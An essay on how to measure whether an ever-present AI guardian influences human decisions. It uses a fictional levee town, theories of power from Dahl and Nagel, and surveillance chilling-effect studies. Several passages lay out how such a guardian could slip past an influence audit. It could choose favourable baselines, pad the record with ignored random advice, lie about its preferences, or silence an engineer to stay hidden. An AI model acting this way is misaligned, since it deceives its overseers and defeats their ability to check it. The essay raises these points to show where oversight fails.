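# Measuring an AI's influence on human decisions when the AI is always present

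## An ever-present guardian and the question "compared with what?"

Several writers on the future of artificial intelligence have proposed a guardian, a very capable AI that prevents catastrophes and leaves all other decisions to people. No such system exists. The proposals differ in how much power the guardian would have and how long it would stay, but most include a similar limit, the non-interference clause. The guardian may stop an invasion or an engineered plague, but it may not influence what people decide beyond that protective task. Checking whether it complies requires knowing what people would have decided without its influence, which is hard to establish when the guardian is always present. A town that knows a guardian is watching the river may build no levee, even if the guardian has never mentioned levees.

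### Proposals for a guardian

An early version of the ever-present guardian is the Sysop, short for system operator. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined an AI that becomes the underlying operating system of the Solar System. He worried that in a future with many independent superintelligences, one would sooner or later be an aggressor, or would shelter a society whose rulers create and torture minds behind unbreakable defences. The Sysop would intervene against such abuses. It would keep a presence on an Earth left to people who prefer to stay biological, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there". Yudkowsky held that omnipotence does not imply meddling, and for someone who dislikes interference he pictured a transparent Sysop. That person could do anything with the matter he controls, and would get an error message only if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed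 at a neighbour's house.

That covers what the Sysop does, but not what people do because they know it is there. Yudkowsky did expect presence to matter for AIs at roughly human level. He thought a trustworthy AI taking part in a political discussion would tend to make the discussion less biased, especially once people respected the AI as fair.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched a more temporary guardian. This system, somewhat above human intelligence, would be connected to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while humanity works out what to build next, and would also help abolish disease and scarcity. It would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. The nearest thing to a non-interference clause is a strong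 inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". The AI would have to predict what the majority would think, without polling them.

Goertzel wrote that building such a system was almost surely impossible in 2011 but might be possible within a couple of decades. He also thought it would be much easier than building a fully benevolent superintelligence. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, arguing that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

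Two later proposals are named after the night-watchman state, a government that only keeps the peace, a concept popularized by the political philosopher Robert Nozick. Eric Neyman's 2025 essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that prevents invasions and large-scale bioterrorism and leaves ordinary crime to states. If a government masses troops, the ASI first tells it that the invasion will fail, and destroys the weapons only if the government carries on. A reader's comment under the essay points out that states now bargain knowing that war is the last resort, so a watchman that rules war out would change the fallback in every negotiation. Two countries might then settle a dispute over fishing rights on different terms, even though the watchman isn't trying to influence those terms.

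Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) is the newest source and has the wording closest to the non-interference clause. It proposes that every spacecraft leaving to settle another star carry an AI that enforces a short code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. Otherwise the inhabitants should govern themselves however they like. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only this code. Such a guarantee requires some way to tell whether the nightwatchman has influenced anything else.

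### Counterfactuals, causal effects and baselines

Anyone who claims that a guardian influenced a decision makes a counterfactual claim, that is, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Statisticians have a compact way of writing such claims down. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set it out in a simplified form of a model that he credited to Donald Rubin. Take a unit *u*, which may be a person, a plot of land or a council. Expose it either to a treatment *t* or to a control *c*, and measure some response *Y* afterwards. The unit has two potential responses, one for each condition, and the causal effect of *t* relative to *c* is the difference between them:

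$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

The words "relative to *c*" are part of the definition. As Holland put it, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". In everyday language people often leave the comparison out, because listeners usually take "A causes B" to mean "compared with not-A". In one of his examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on a novel arithmetic programme and then sits a test. The effect he had in mind is the difference between that score and the one the same child would have got on the standard programme. The effect would presumably be much larger if the comparison were a year of no arithmetic at all, and both figures would be correct.

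The baseline, or control condition, is clear for a light switch, because the alternative to flicking it is leaving it alone. For a guardian, "not-A" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody ever built the guardian, that it is running but keeps quiet, or that its operators have shut it down. Carroll and colleagues ask the same question, "relative to what?", about changes in people's preferences. Research on AI systems meant to change little in the world faces it too. The review *Low-impact agency* (2023) calls the choice of a default world "the baseline problem" and distinguishes an AI that nobody ever turned on from one that is on and does nothing.

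A second difficulty is often confused with this one. Nobody can observe both potential responses of the same unit, since the child takes one programme or the other. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. One way is to assume that a unit responds today as it did yesterday, and try the conditions in turn. The other is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, by exposing some units to *t* and others to *c*.

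If an ever-present guardian watches over every council, none is left to serve as a control group. Removing the guardian from a council may not provide one either, because a council that has lived with a guardian for decades may not behave like one that never had it. Even if we knew every potential response exactly, we would still have to decide which ones to compare.

### Four ways to change a decision

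A guardian can affect a decision by existing, by being known to people, by being available to help, and by acting.

Few of the proposals describe a guardian that exists without people knowing about it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a list drawn from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, includes a "Protector God" that hides well enough for many humans to doubt that it exists. If such an AI has done nothing yet in a given place, it is hard to see how it could affect a vote there. If it has secretly been stopping floods for a century, its past actions will affect the town council's decisions, because the town's records will show a river that rarely floods and the council will plan for one.

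A guardian changes more when people know about it, because those who expect it to step in adjust before it has done anything. This is called an anticipated reaction. Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* distinguishes two worries about help that the strong give to the weak. The help can be so powerful that the outcome no longer depends on the choices of the people helped, or people can believe it to be so reliable that they feel no pressure to use their own strength. Since the second worry is about belief, Yudkowsky asked whether the helper could lie by announcing that no help will come and then helping anyway. He noted that this had not worked too well for the central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, though a superintelligence might deceive better.

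The effect of being able to consult the guardian is narrower than the effect of knowing it exists. A council that could ask the guardian any question this evening may not hire a hydrologist, even if it never asks. The guardian could remove this availability effect, while remaining well known, by announcing that it rescues people but answers no questions.

The remaining influence comes from the guardian's actions, such as giving a warning, answering a question or disabling a weapon. Rules for AI systems most naturally address actions because actions leave a record. But a log of everything a guardian did would not show that the council never hired a hydrologist.

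### The levee example

A town lies on a river that floods, and its council is about to vote on a levee, an earth bank that would keep high water out of the streets. A guardian stands ready to get people out in time if the water rises far enough to drown anyone. It will not save the shops, the cellars or the harvest, so a levee would still be worth something. No flood on this river has yet required the guardian to act. The town and all the numbers are fictional.

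In each of six situations, the council has some probability of voting to build the levee, which can be read as the share of votes that would favour it if the same situation occurred many times. The two right-hand columns show the differences when each situation's probability is subtracted from the probability when the guardian answers the council's question about flood risk (0.60) and from the probability when the guardian is known and silent (0.40).

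| Situation | Probability that the council votes to build | Influence of the answer, measured from here | Influence of silence, measured from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardian never existed | 0.90 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| It exists, and nobody knows | 0.90 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| The council knows of it, and it is silent | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0 |
| The council knows of it, and it answers the question about flood risk | 0.60 | 0 | −0.20 |
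| Its operators switched it off after twenty years | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| The council knows of it and decides after full reflection | 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

Without a guardian, the council fears drownings and nearly always builds the levee. Once it knows nobody will drown, the levee looks like an expensive way to protect cellars. When the council hears the answer, it remembers how much else a flood would ruin, and some of the votes for building return. Switching the guardian off after twenty years does not restore the old 0.90, because the engineers have retired and few people remember fearing the river. A council that thinks the matter through with full information about the flood risk and the guardian builds more often than one that merely hears the answer, but less often than one that never had a guardian.

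Suppose the guardian answers, and three residents argue about whether it pushed the council. An old woman who remembers the town before the guardian says it made the levee less likely by 0.30. The clerk who handed over the question says it made the levee more likely by 0.20, since the council would otherwise have heard nothing. A philosophy teacher compares the vote with what the councillors would have concluded on reflection, and says the guardian made the levee less likely by 0.15. All three accept every number in the table, but they disagree about the sign of the influence because each subtracts a different baseline. Compared with removing the guardian, its answer makes the levee only 0.05 more likely.

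Silence has no influence when measured against itself, which is what most people would expect of a machine that did nothing. But its influence is negative when measured against every other situation in the table. It is −0.50 against a world that never had a guardian, which is larger in magnitude than any influence the answer has.

In the table, the guardian's existence alone changes nothing (0.90 to 0.90). Knowledge and availability together lower the figure by 0.50, and the answer raises it by 0.20, for a total change of −0.30. We can't tell from the table how much of the −0.50 comes from knowledge and how much from availability. Separating them would require another situation, in which everyone knows that the guardian will rescue people but won't answer questions.

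The choice of baseline also changes what the non-interference clause would require. Suppose the guardian must reduce its influence on the vote to zero. If the baseline is its own silence, it must not answer. If the baseline is the world without it, silence is the worst breach available, and even answering is not enough, so the guardian would have to campaign for the levee until the probability was back at 0.90. If the baseline is removal, the target is 0.55, slightly less than a full answer produces, so the guardian would have to hold something back. A guardian free to choose its baseline case by case could measure its answers against removal and its silences against silence, and report almost no influence year after year without stating a false number.

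Most attempts to choose a baseline start from one of three candidates. The first is the world without the AI, here 0.90. People can imagine this world but not observe it, and the closest they can come in practice is to remove the AI, which gives 0.55. The second is the AI's default policy, or what it normally does. If that is an inaction policy, under which the AI runs and always takes the "do nothing" action, the baseline is 0.40. If the guardian routinely answers every question, the baseline is 0.60, and a refusal to answer then counts as an influence of −0.20. The third is the reflective counterfactual, which is what the council would decide with full information and undisturbed deliberation, here 0.75. That figure is for a council that knows it has a guardian. An equally careful council in a world without one might decide differently, and the table doesn't include a figure for that case.

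## Anticipated reactions in politics and under surveillance

Decades before anyone proposed a guardian, political scientists were trying to measure the influence people have without acting. A president who rarely vetoes a bill may still decide much of what the legislature passes, because its members drop the bills they expect him to veto. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, had formulated this as the rule of anticipated reactions by 1937, and he later devoted a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963) to influence and the rule.

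An investigator measuring influence usually looks for an act and then for the response to it. With an anticipated reaction, the response comes first, and the act that would explain it may never happen. Herbert Simon addressed this problem in 1953, in notes on observing and measuring political power. Yet the political theorist Abizadeh lists Simon among the writers who hold that power must operate through actions. On that view, the legislators' caution could still count as the president's influence if they learned it from his earlier vetoes. The levee council has no earlier action to learn from, since the guardian has never needed to act on its river.

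### Dahl's formula

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl wanted a definition that would let him rank people by how much power they have. He began with two men giving orders to drivers. One stands on a street corner and commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they were already doing so. The other is a policeman who changes what drivers do by sending cars left or right at a crossing where most would have gone straight ahead. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, so his measure applies to influence too.

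Let *w* be something that an actor A does, and *x* a response by the person A is dealing with. Dahl called the amount of power *M*, after the German *Macht*, and defined it as

$$M = P(x \mid A \text{ does } w) - P(x \mid A \text{ does not do } w) = p_1 - p_2$$

In his example, he is a professor and Jones is his student. The probability that Jones will read *The Great Transformation* over the holidays is about 0.01. If the professor politely asks him to read it, the probability doesn't change, so *M* is zero and the request gives him no power. The professor then threatens to fail Jones unless he reads the book, and the probability rises to 0.99. The professor's power over Jones's holiday reading, by means of that threat, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

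*M* can be as low as −1. If a father's request to mow the lawn reliably makes his son go swimming, when the boy would otherwise have stayed at home, the father has negative power over him. Dahl noted that people often credited Stalin with negative power over the American Congress when it voted on foreign aid. *M* doesn't depend on A's intentions, which suits a non-interference clause because a guardian may change a vote without meaning to.

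The formula has the same form as Holland's causal effect, though Dahl deliberately did not address whether power is a kind of cause. In the levee example, it gives the clerk's figure of +0.20 for the guardian's answer. It gives zero for the guardian's silence, because the guardian is present, known about and silent in both terms.

The professor is present in both terms too. The 0.01 is Jones's chance of reading the book when a professor who could fail him has made no threat, not his chance at a college where nobody could fail him. The difference hardly matters in Dahl's story, because Jones isn't expecting trouble. But suppose older students have told Jones that this professor fails anyone who skips the holiday reading. His chance of reading the book without an explicit threat might then be 0.80, and a threat would add only 0.19. By Dahl's measure, the professor would have lost most of his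 power, even though Jones has become more afraid of him.

Dahl's account of where power comes from is part of the problem. He called the resources behind power its base, which for a president includes patronage and the veto. He wrote that the base is "inert, passive" until someone exploits it. The guardian's ability to rescue people is a base in this sense, but it lowered the levee from 0.90 to 0.40 without the guardian using it.

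Dahl also required that A's attempt come before the response, and that there be some connection between A and the other person, with no "action at a distance". He meant these conditions to help researchers discard false leads early. For example, a company's president may seem powerful because everyone obeys the policies he announces, even though the head of sales proposed each one to him first. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that requiring a positive action and a demonstrable connection excludes influence through anticipated reactions and through the manipulation of information.

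Influence that the formula leaves out may be called luck. *Power and Luck*, by Lukes and Haglund, describes a distinction drawn by the political philosopher Brian Barry. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. Suppose the guardian would prefer that the town not build a levee. If the guardian says nothing, the probability that the town doesn't build is 0.60, and someone applying Barry's terms would naturally call all of that luck. But in a town that never had a guardian, that probability is only 0.10. The other 0.50 comes from the guardian's reputation.

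A guardian bound by a clause written in Dahl's terms could easily comply by speaking as little as possible and letting people predict what it would do. The better their predictions, the less its explicit acts would add to *M*.

### The chameleon in the Senate

Dahl had a different worry about his measure, which arose when he tried to apply it. With James March and David Nasatir he ranked 34 US senators who had served continuously from 1946 to 1954 by their influence on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy. Ideally, they would have compared what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it, or did nothing. Call the probabilities that the bill passed in these cases *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The senator's influence when he works for a bill is *p*₁ − *p*₃, and his influence when he works against one is *p*₃ − *p*₂. If the two are added, the awkward middle term drops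 out:

$$M^* = (p_1 - p_3) + (p_3 - p_2) = p_1 - p_2$$

This was convenient, because nobody keeps records of what senators do before a vote. The records show only votes for or against, with no entry for doing nothing. Dahl and his colleagues therefore took each senator's vote as a sign of what he had worked for beforehand. Their published ranking compared senators in pairs instead of using *M\**, but it also used votes in place of senators' earlier efforts.

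Dahl used the term "chameleon" for a senator who takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes that way. If he guesses perfectly, his *M\** is 1, the highest possible score, because every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails. Yet he has influenced nobody, and the Senate has in effect decided his votes. A special case is the "satellite", who follows one other senator. If Senator Hoey had simply followed Senator George, whom most observers thought the most powerful man in the Senate on these subjects, Hoey would have ranked as high as George. Dahl stressed that he had no evidence that Hoey did this.

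The chameleon is the person who adjusts in an anticipated reaction. He matches his position to what he expects the Senate to do, and the record makes it look as if the Senate had adjusted to him. Dahl's conditional probabilities describe how often two things go together, and influence in either direction can produce the same frequencies. Dahl's remedy, simple in principle, was to treat the chameleon as someone who does nothing. In practice, this requires observing senators before they vote, and Dahl doubted that anyone would ever have many such observations.

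A town would have the same difficulty with an AI guardian that gives advice. If the council had voted as the guardian recommended for fifty years, the minutes would not show why. The guardian may have persuaded the councillors. It may instead have predicted each vote and recommended whatever was going to win, which a very capable AI could do better than any senator. Or the councillors may have guessed its recommendation and made up their minds before it spoke.

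A guardian could also make itself look weaker than it is. Dahl equated an actor A's lack of power with statistical independence, meaning that the response is just as likely whether or not A acts. The guardian could give random advice on matters it doesn't care about and let the council ignore it, which would add many cases of independence to the record. An auditor who averaged over all the town's votes would then find little influence, even if the council had followed every hint about the one dam the guardian cared about.

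### Changing what the guardian is known to want

In a 1968 paper, Nagel proposed modifying the economist John Harsanyi's extension of Dahl's concept to allow directly for anticipated reactions. His book *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) offered a more thorough solution, defining power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. To test for power under this definition, one asks what would have happened if A had wanted something else, rather than if A had acted differently. This deals with the timing problem because the president's dislike of a bill exists before the legislators drop it, even if he never vetoes it.

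For a guardian, this suggests a preference-variation baseline, in which the guardian has the same abilities and stays just as silent, but people know it wants something different. If the levee councillors had known from the start that their guardian was indifferent to floods, they would fear drownings as much as if they had no guardian, and would vote to build with probability 0.90. With the actual guardian, that probability is 0.40. Against this baseline, the actual guardian's silence therefore has an influence of 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50, whereas Dahl's formula gives zero.

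A simple model of the council's reasoning makes clear why the known wish matters so much. Let *q* be the probability the councillors give to a serious flood, *L* the weight they put on the deaths it would cause without a rescue, *S* the damage to shops and cellars, and *C* the cost of the levee. Let *r* be their confidence that the guardian would get everyone out. Assuming that the levee would hold, they build it if

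$$q\,[(1-r)L + S] > C$$

The inequality has no term for anything the guardian has done. They count both the lives and the shops if there is no guardian or they know it to be indifferent (*r* is zero), but only the shops if they trust the guardian completely (*r* is one).

The old woman's baseline, the town before the guardian, also gives −0.50 for silence. The two baselines match here because rescue is the only thing the guardian contributes to this vote. If the guardian had also prevented two wars, a town that never had one might be too poor to afford a levee. The preference-variation baseline would exclude the effect of preventing the wars and isolate the one preference that matters for floods. It also doesn't require imagining a history in which nobody built the guardian.

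The drawback of this repair is that the councillors respond to what they believe the guardian wants, and they may be wrong. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, a paper on measuring power in voting bodies, argues that people, unlike the parts of a vacuum cleaner, respond to the behaviour they anticipate from others. It adds that this strategic behaviour is based on "known or suspected" preferences. The difference between known and suspected preferences matters a great deal for Nagel's definition.

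Suppose the guardian is indifferent to floods, but the town firmly believes that it will rescue everyone. The council votes to build with probability 0.40. The guardian's real wishes have no effect on the vote, because the probability would still be 0.40 if they were different and the town's belief stayed the same. Changing the belief would raise it to 0.90. Under a clause that counts only the effects of real wishes, the guardian would not be in breach, even though the town's belief about it makes the council less likely to build. If the clause counts the effects of believed wishes, a careless newspaper article could put the guardian in breach overnight. The guardian could end the breach only by correcting the article, which would also influence the vote.

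Varying what the councillors believe the guardian wants is the better way to explain why the council voted as it did, because that belief affects how they vote. It is a worse guide to what the guardian is responsible for. A clause that uses this baseline would probably also need a rule about which false beliefs the guardian must correct and how.

The comparison also requires choosing an alternative wish for the guardian. Indifference to floods seems the obvious choice, but people might instead imagine a guardian that wants every river town to have a levee, and a council might build one simply to please it. The guardian in the example may also have no preference about levees. It cares about drownings, and the council draws its own conclusions about levees. Read strictly, Nagel's definition concerns preferences about the outcome in question, which is the vote. A guardian could truthfully report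 that it has no preference about any town's vote and claim a score of zero, even if every council along the river relied on it.

A simpler option for a guardian willing to deceive would be to persuade the town that it was indifferent to floods while staying ready to intervene. This is close to the lie that Yudkowsky considered in *Free to Optimize*. The council's belief would then already match the baseline, so the test would find no influence.

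### Issues that never come to a vote

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that researchers who studied power through actual decisions were missing half of it. People can also use a community's values, myths and procedures to confine its decisions to safe issues, so that a dispute never reaches a vote. They were mainly criticizing how political scientists chose what to study, and only indirectly Dahl's formula, but their argument also applies to the levee. If everyone in the town takes it for granted that the guardian handles floods, the mayor may never put a levee on the agenda, and there would be no vote to compute a probability for. Researchers could meet this objection by asking whether a levee gets built instead of how the council votes, but they would first have to think of the levee.

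Steven Lukes, a political theorist, raised a harder problem. The powerful can also shape what other people want, so that they willingly support policies that work against their interests. A consensus may then be a product of power, and it isn't obvious how an observer would find out. Suppose the council has lived with its guardian for twenty years, and the guardian announces that it is indifferent to floods. The figure would probably end up closer to 0.55, its value after the operators switch the guardian off, than to 0.90. Measured from 0.55, the guardian's silence has an influence of only −0.15. A test that changes the known wish today would therefore miss most of the effect of two decades of reliance, and a guardian that had shaped the council for longer would get a better score.

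Nagel's baseline works best when the guardian is new or the council's wishes haven't had time to change. It is still much better than a formula that gives every silent guardian a zero. The same zero arises in AI research when designers compare an AI with a version of it that does nothing.

### What changed in June 2013

The levee figures are invented, so showing that knowledge alone changes what people do requires a real case in which something powerful stayed the same while people learned about it. The closest large example began in June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed PRISM, an online surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). PRISM was already running before the leak, but few people had heard of it. In the levee table, this would be a move from the second row, where the guardian exists but nobody knows about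 it, to the third, where people know about it but it stays silent.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tested whether people had read less on Wikipedia about topics that might attract the government's attention. A chilling effect is a reluctance to do something legal for fear of how the authorities might respond. Penney compared monthly page views before and after June 2013 for 48 articles on terrorism-related topics, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Views fell by nearly 30 percent, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group where Penney was a fellow. The drop was larger for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially sensitive for privacy.

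The difference between more and less sensitive topics is the most persuasive evidence. A general fall in Wikipedia's traffic would affect both, but fear of being watched should have more effect on articles that readers found embarrassing or risky.

But everyone learned about PRISM at more or less the same time, so Penney had no comparison group of readers who hadn't heard about it. Anything else that changed the readership of these articles around June 2013 could be mistaken for an effect of the revelations. For instance, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have sent people to articles about terrorism for a few weeks, and traffic would then have fallen again with or without Snowden. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, says only that the revelations "coincided with" a significant drop in views.

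Privacy activist Alex Marthews and MIT economist Catherine Tucker had already studied Google searches in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), treating the revelations as an outside shock to what people knew about surveillance. According to The Living Library's summary, their data covered 282 search terms in eleven countries, and independent raters scored each term for sensitivity. Many of the terms came from a list that a Department of Homeland Security agency used to monitor social media, according to Priceonomics, and the study also used 50 others. Across countries, people became less likely to use search terms that they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

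Tucker saw reasons to doubt beforehand that there would be any effect. In her account, published by Wittes (2014) as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, she allowed that the revelations might not interest many people. The effect the two researchers found was small. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* relays Penney's description of earlier Google research, which reported a fall of about 5 percent that faded after a few months. In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), the statistics blog StatsChat complained that people were wildly exaggerating the result by writing that Americans had stopped using forbidden words. According to StatsChat, searches in general had kept growing while searches for suspicious words had slipped slightly.

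The results also differ between countries, and the differences are hard to interpret. In 2014, StatsChat found the change only in the United States, whereas the 2015 version of the study reports it across countries. Priceonomics adds that people outside the United States cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "escorts", while Americans didn't. If fear of the US government were the whole explanation, we would expect Americans to react at least as strongly. Perhaps people elsewhere worried that the NSA would invade their privacy, while Americans worried that it would treat them as suspects.

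Another weakness of search data is that someone who switches to another search engine disappears from Google's figures, even if they are just as curious as before. Penney preferred Wikipedia because the Wikimedia Foundation publishes much richer data than Google Trends, but Wikipedia's readers could also switch to other sites.

Surveys suggest the same, but they rely on self-reports. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, described in a press report that Strategic Study India (2016) reposted, about 87 percent of American adults had heard of the Snowden stories. Around a third of those, or a little under 30 percent of all adults, said they had changed their internet or phone habits as a result. About 13 percent said they avoided certain terms online, and 14 percent said they talked face to face more often instead of by phone.

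Together, the studies make it likely that knowledge of surveillance alone changed behaviour, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The figures of nearly 30 percent and about 5 percent measure different quantities, because they come from different websites and topics, and neither should be used directly in a model of a guardian. The Google effect may also have been temporary, while a guardian that is always present would matter mostly through lasting effects.

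The baseline is also impure, because some people already suspected before June 2013 that the government was watching and had presumably changed their behaviour. The studies therefore measure how behaviour changed when that suspicion was confirmed. The programme's influence could be larger when compared with a world without it. Under Dahl's formula, the programme would still have no influence over a reader who closed the page on car bombs, because the NSA did nothing to that reader before or after the leak.

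Surveillance and rescue also affect people differently. A reader who fears the NSA avoids something that might bring a response, while the council saves its money because it expects one. Fear of punishment and trust in help may differ in strength and in how quickly they fade. The studies support the first link in the levee example, from knowledge to behaviour, but they don't show how heavily a council would rely on a guardian.

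### A guardian that hides

If knowing about the AI causes the anticipated reactions, hiding it should reduce them. Tegmark's "Protector God" is almost hidden, but many people would doubt its existence without ruling it out, so some anticipated reactions would remain. In the model of the council's reasoning, a councillor who half believes in a rescuer has an *r* between zero and one, and is a little less worried about the river. Only a perfectly hidden guardian brings *r* to zero and the figure back to 0.90, provided its past actions haven't distorted the council's estimate of *q*.

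Such a guardian has no influence on the levee vote by most of the baselines so far. The town votes as it would if it had never had a guardian, and there is no influence by Nagel's test either, because nobody can respond to the wishes of something they have never heard of. Yet the council is now paying for protection against drownings that won't happen. If it knew about the guardian and thought the matter over, it would build with probability 0.75. Its decision matches that of a town without a guardian because secrecy kept it from learning a fact that would have changed its mind.

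The town also loses the chance to consent. People can't accept, refuse or set conditions for an arrangement they don't know exists, and they can't dismiss the guardian. Even if its builder had agreed to a non-interference clause, the people it protects couldn't enforce it, because they would have no way of noticing a breach. American internet users were in a similar position before June 2013. The surveillance had little or no chilling effect on their reading yet, and most of them couldn't object to it because they hadn't heard of it.

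The guardian would also find it hard to keep this secret without interfering. Its score stays low only until someone reveals that it exists, because people then start to anticipate its reactions. A hidden guardian that wanted to keep its influence on every town's decisions at zero would therefore have a reason to stop an engineer from publishing what she had noticed about the river. The clause forbids such interference, but only the guardian would know that it had happened.

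## Power that is held but never used

A hidden guardian may be able to overturn any decision but never do so, because nobody happens to make a decision it would overturn. Every vote then comes out as it would have without the guardian, so the guardian has no influence if influence means changing what people decide. But the voters still had fewer options than they thought. Philosophers disagree about whether losing options in this way matters for moral responsibility and for political freedom.

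### Frankfurt's man in the background

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle, then accepted by almost every philosopher, that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. He built up to his counterexample with several cases, each about a man called Jones. In each case, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it.

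In one version of Frankfurt's example, Jones panics at a threat, forgets his own decision and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt doesn't hold him responsible for the act. In another version, Jones takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts because of the decision he had already made. Frankfurt considers him fully responsible, because the threat played no part in what he did.

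These two men are already a problem for anyone who measures influence by removing the suspected cause. Both had already decided what to do, so they would presumably have done the same thing without the threat. The measured influence is therefore zero for each, although fear drove one and not the other. Frankfurt admits that in real life it would be very hard to tell which man we were looking at.

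A critic could still say that the calmer Jones had an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt changed the example. A man named Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. Black can tell what Jones will choose, perhaps because Jones's face has always twitched before one choice and never before the other. If Jones is about to choose something else, Black will make him choose what Black wants, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones then decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

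Jones could not have done otherwise, but "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence", and Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as if Black had not been there. He adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does, or natural forces with no will, could take Black's place.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the common objection that Jones kept a "flicker of freedom" because he could have shown the sign that triggers Black. But a sign such as a twitch isn't much of an alternative, and it would not have changed what Jones ended up doing.

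Frankfurt was asking why Jones acted, and it is reasonable to leave Black out of that explanation, but an account of what Jones was able to do has to include Black.

### A vote the council never holds

Suppose the levee town also has older flood defences, a river wall and a set of pumps, and that nobody knows about the guardian. Without the wall and the pumps, the water would rise too fast for the guardian to get everyone out, so it would overturn any vote to dismantle all the defences. The probability that the council votes to do this in the next ten years is 0.02, perhaps because the town runs short of money. In fact, nobody proposes the idea and the council never votes on it.

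| Over the next ten years | Without the guardian | With the unknown guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the council votes to dismantle | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability that the defences go | 0.02 | 0 |
| What the council can bring about | Keep them or dismantle them | Keep them |

The guardian's influence on the vote is 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. Calculated in advance, its effect on the defences is to lower the probability of their removal by 0.02. If we looked back after the ten years, we would find no effect on the defences either, because there was nothing for the guardian to overturn. The last row of the table would be the same whether the probability of the vote was one half or one in a million.

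An AI influences people when it changes what they decide, and it limits their options when it reduces what they can bring about. It can do either without the other. A guardian that talks the council out of dismantling the defences influences the decision but leaves both options open. The unknown guardian doesn't affect the decision but closes an option. Detecting that would require comparing what the town could attain with and without the AI, whatever the town actually chose.

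Black would have changed Jones's mind before he decided, but the guardian would act only after the vote, so the council keeps more than a flicker of freedom. If the council voted to remove the pumps and then couldn't, it would learn that something was protecting them.

The non-interference clause might allow this veto, since it prevents drownings. But the measured influence would be the same for a veto over the school budget. If the clause covers only decisions, a guardian that predicts votes well could block every option the town was not about to choose, and its measured influence would stay at zero. Many of those options might never matter to anyone, but the town would miss the others only after its wishes had changed.

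### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the town has lost some of its freedom. He is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a tradition in which being free means having no master. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines a person as free to make a choice to the extent that nobody else has "the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. Someone with that ability dominates that person, even without using it. Pettit calls the absence of such power "freedom as non-domination."

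The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only while the master stays well disposed, so he acts by permission. He is better off than a slave with a cruel master, but he is still just as much a slave. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) repeats two of Pettit's other examples: a rider who lets a horse go where it likes but keeps hold of the reins, and a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will. On Pettit's view, it makes no difference how likely the doorkeeper is to shut one.

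The word "uncontrolled" means that some interference isn't domination. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice on his own terms, so she doesn't dominate him. She would dominate him if she made him wait out of concern for his health without any such arrangement. Goodwill and a firm belief that interfering is wrong don't count as control, because people can change their minds or act against their principles. Control requires either an external check on the powerful person or something internal that makes them unable to interfere, such as a phobia.

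Pettit holds that only an agent that can interfere voluntarily can dominate anyone, so it matters greatly to him, as it didn't for Frankfurt's purposes, whether Black is a man, a machine or a force of nature. A landslide that would block the road out of town limits the council's options but doesn't dominate the council, because a landslide can't choose whether to block the road. A guardian that judges each case and could judge it differently is much more like the doorkeeper than the landslide, and it would dominate the town even while nobody knew about it.

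### How likely is interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think the older idea of freedom as non-interference can explain what is wrong with the kindly master. According to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, they argue that a person's freedom now depends partly on the current probability that others will interfere later, even if they never do. People under someone's arbitrary power are in fact more likely to suffer interference, so the slave is less free than his neighbours even in a year when the master leaves him alone.

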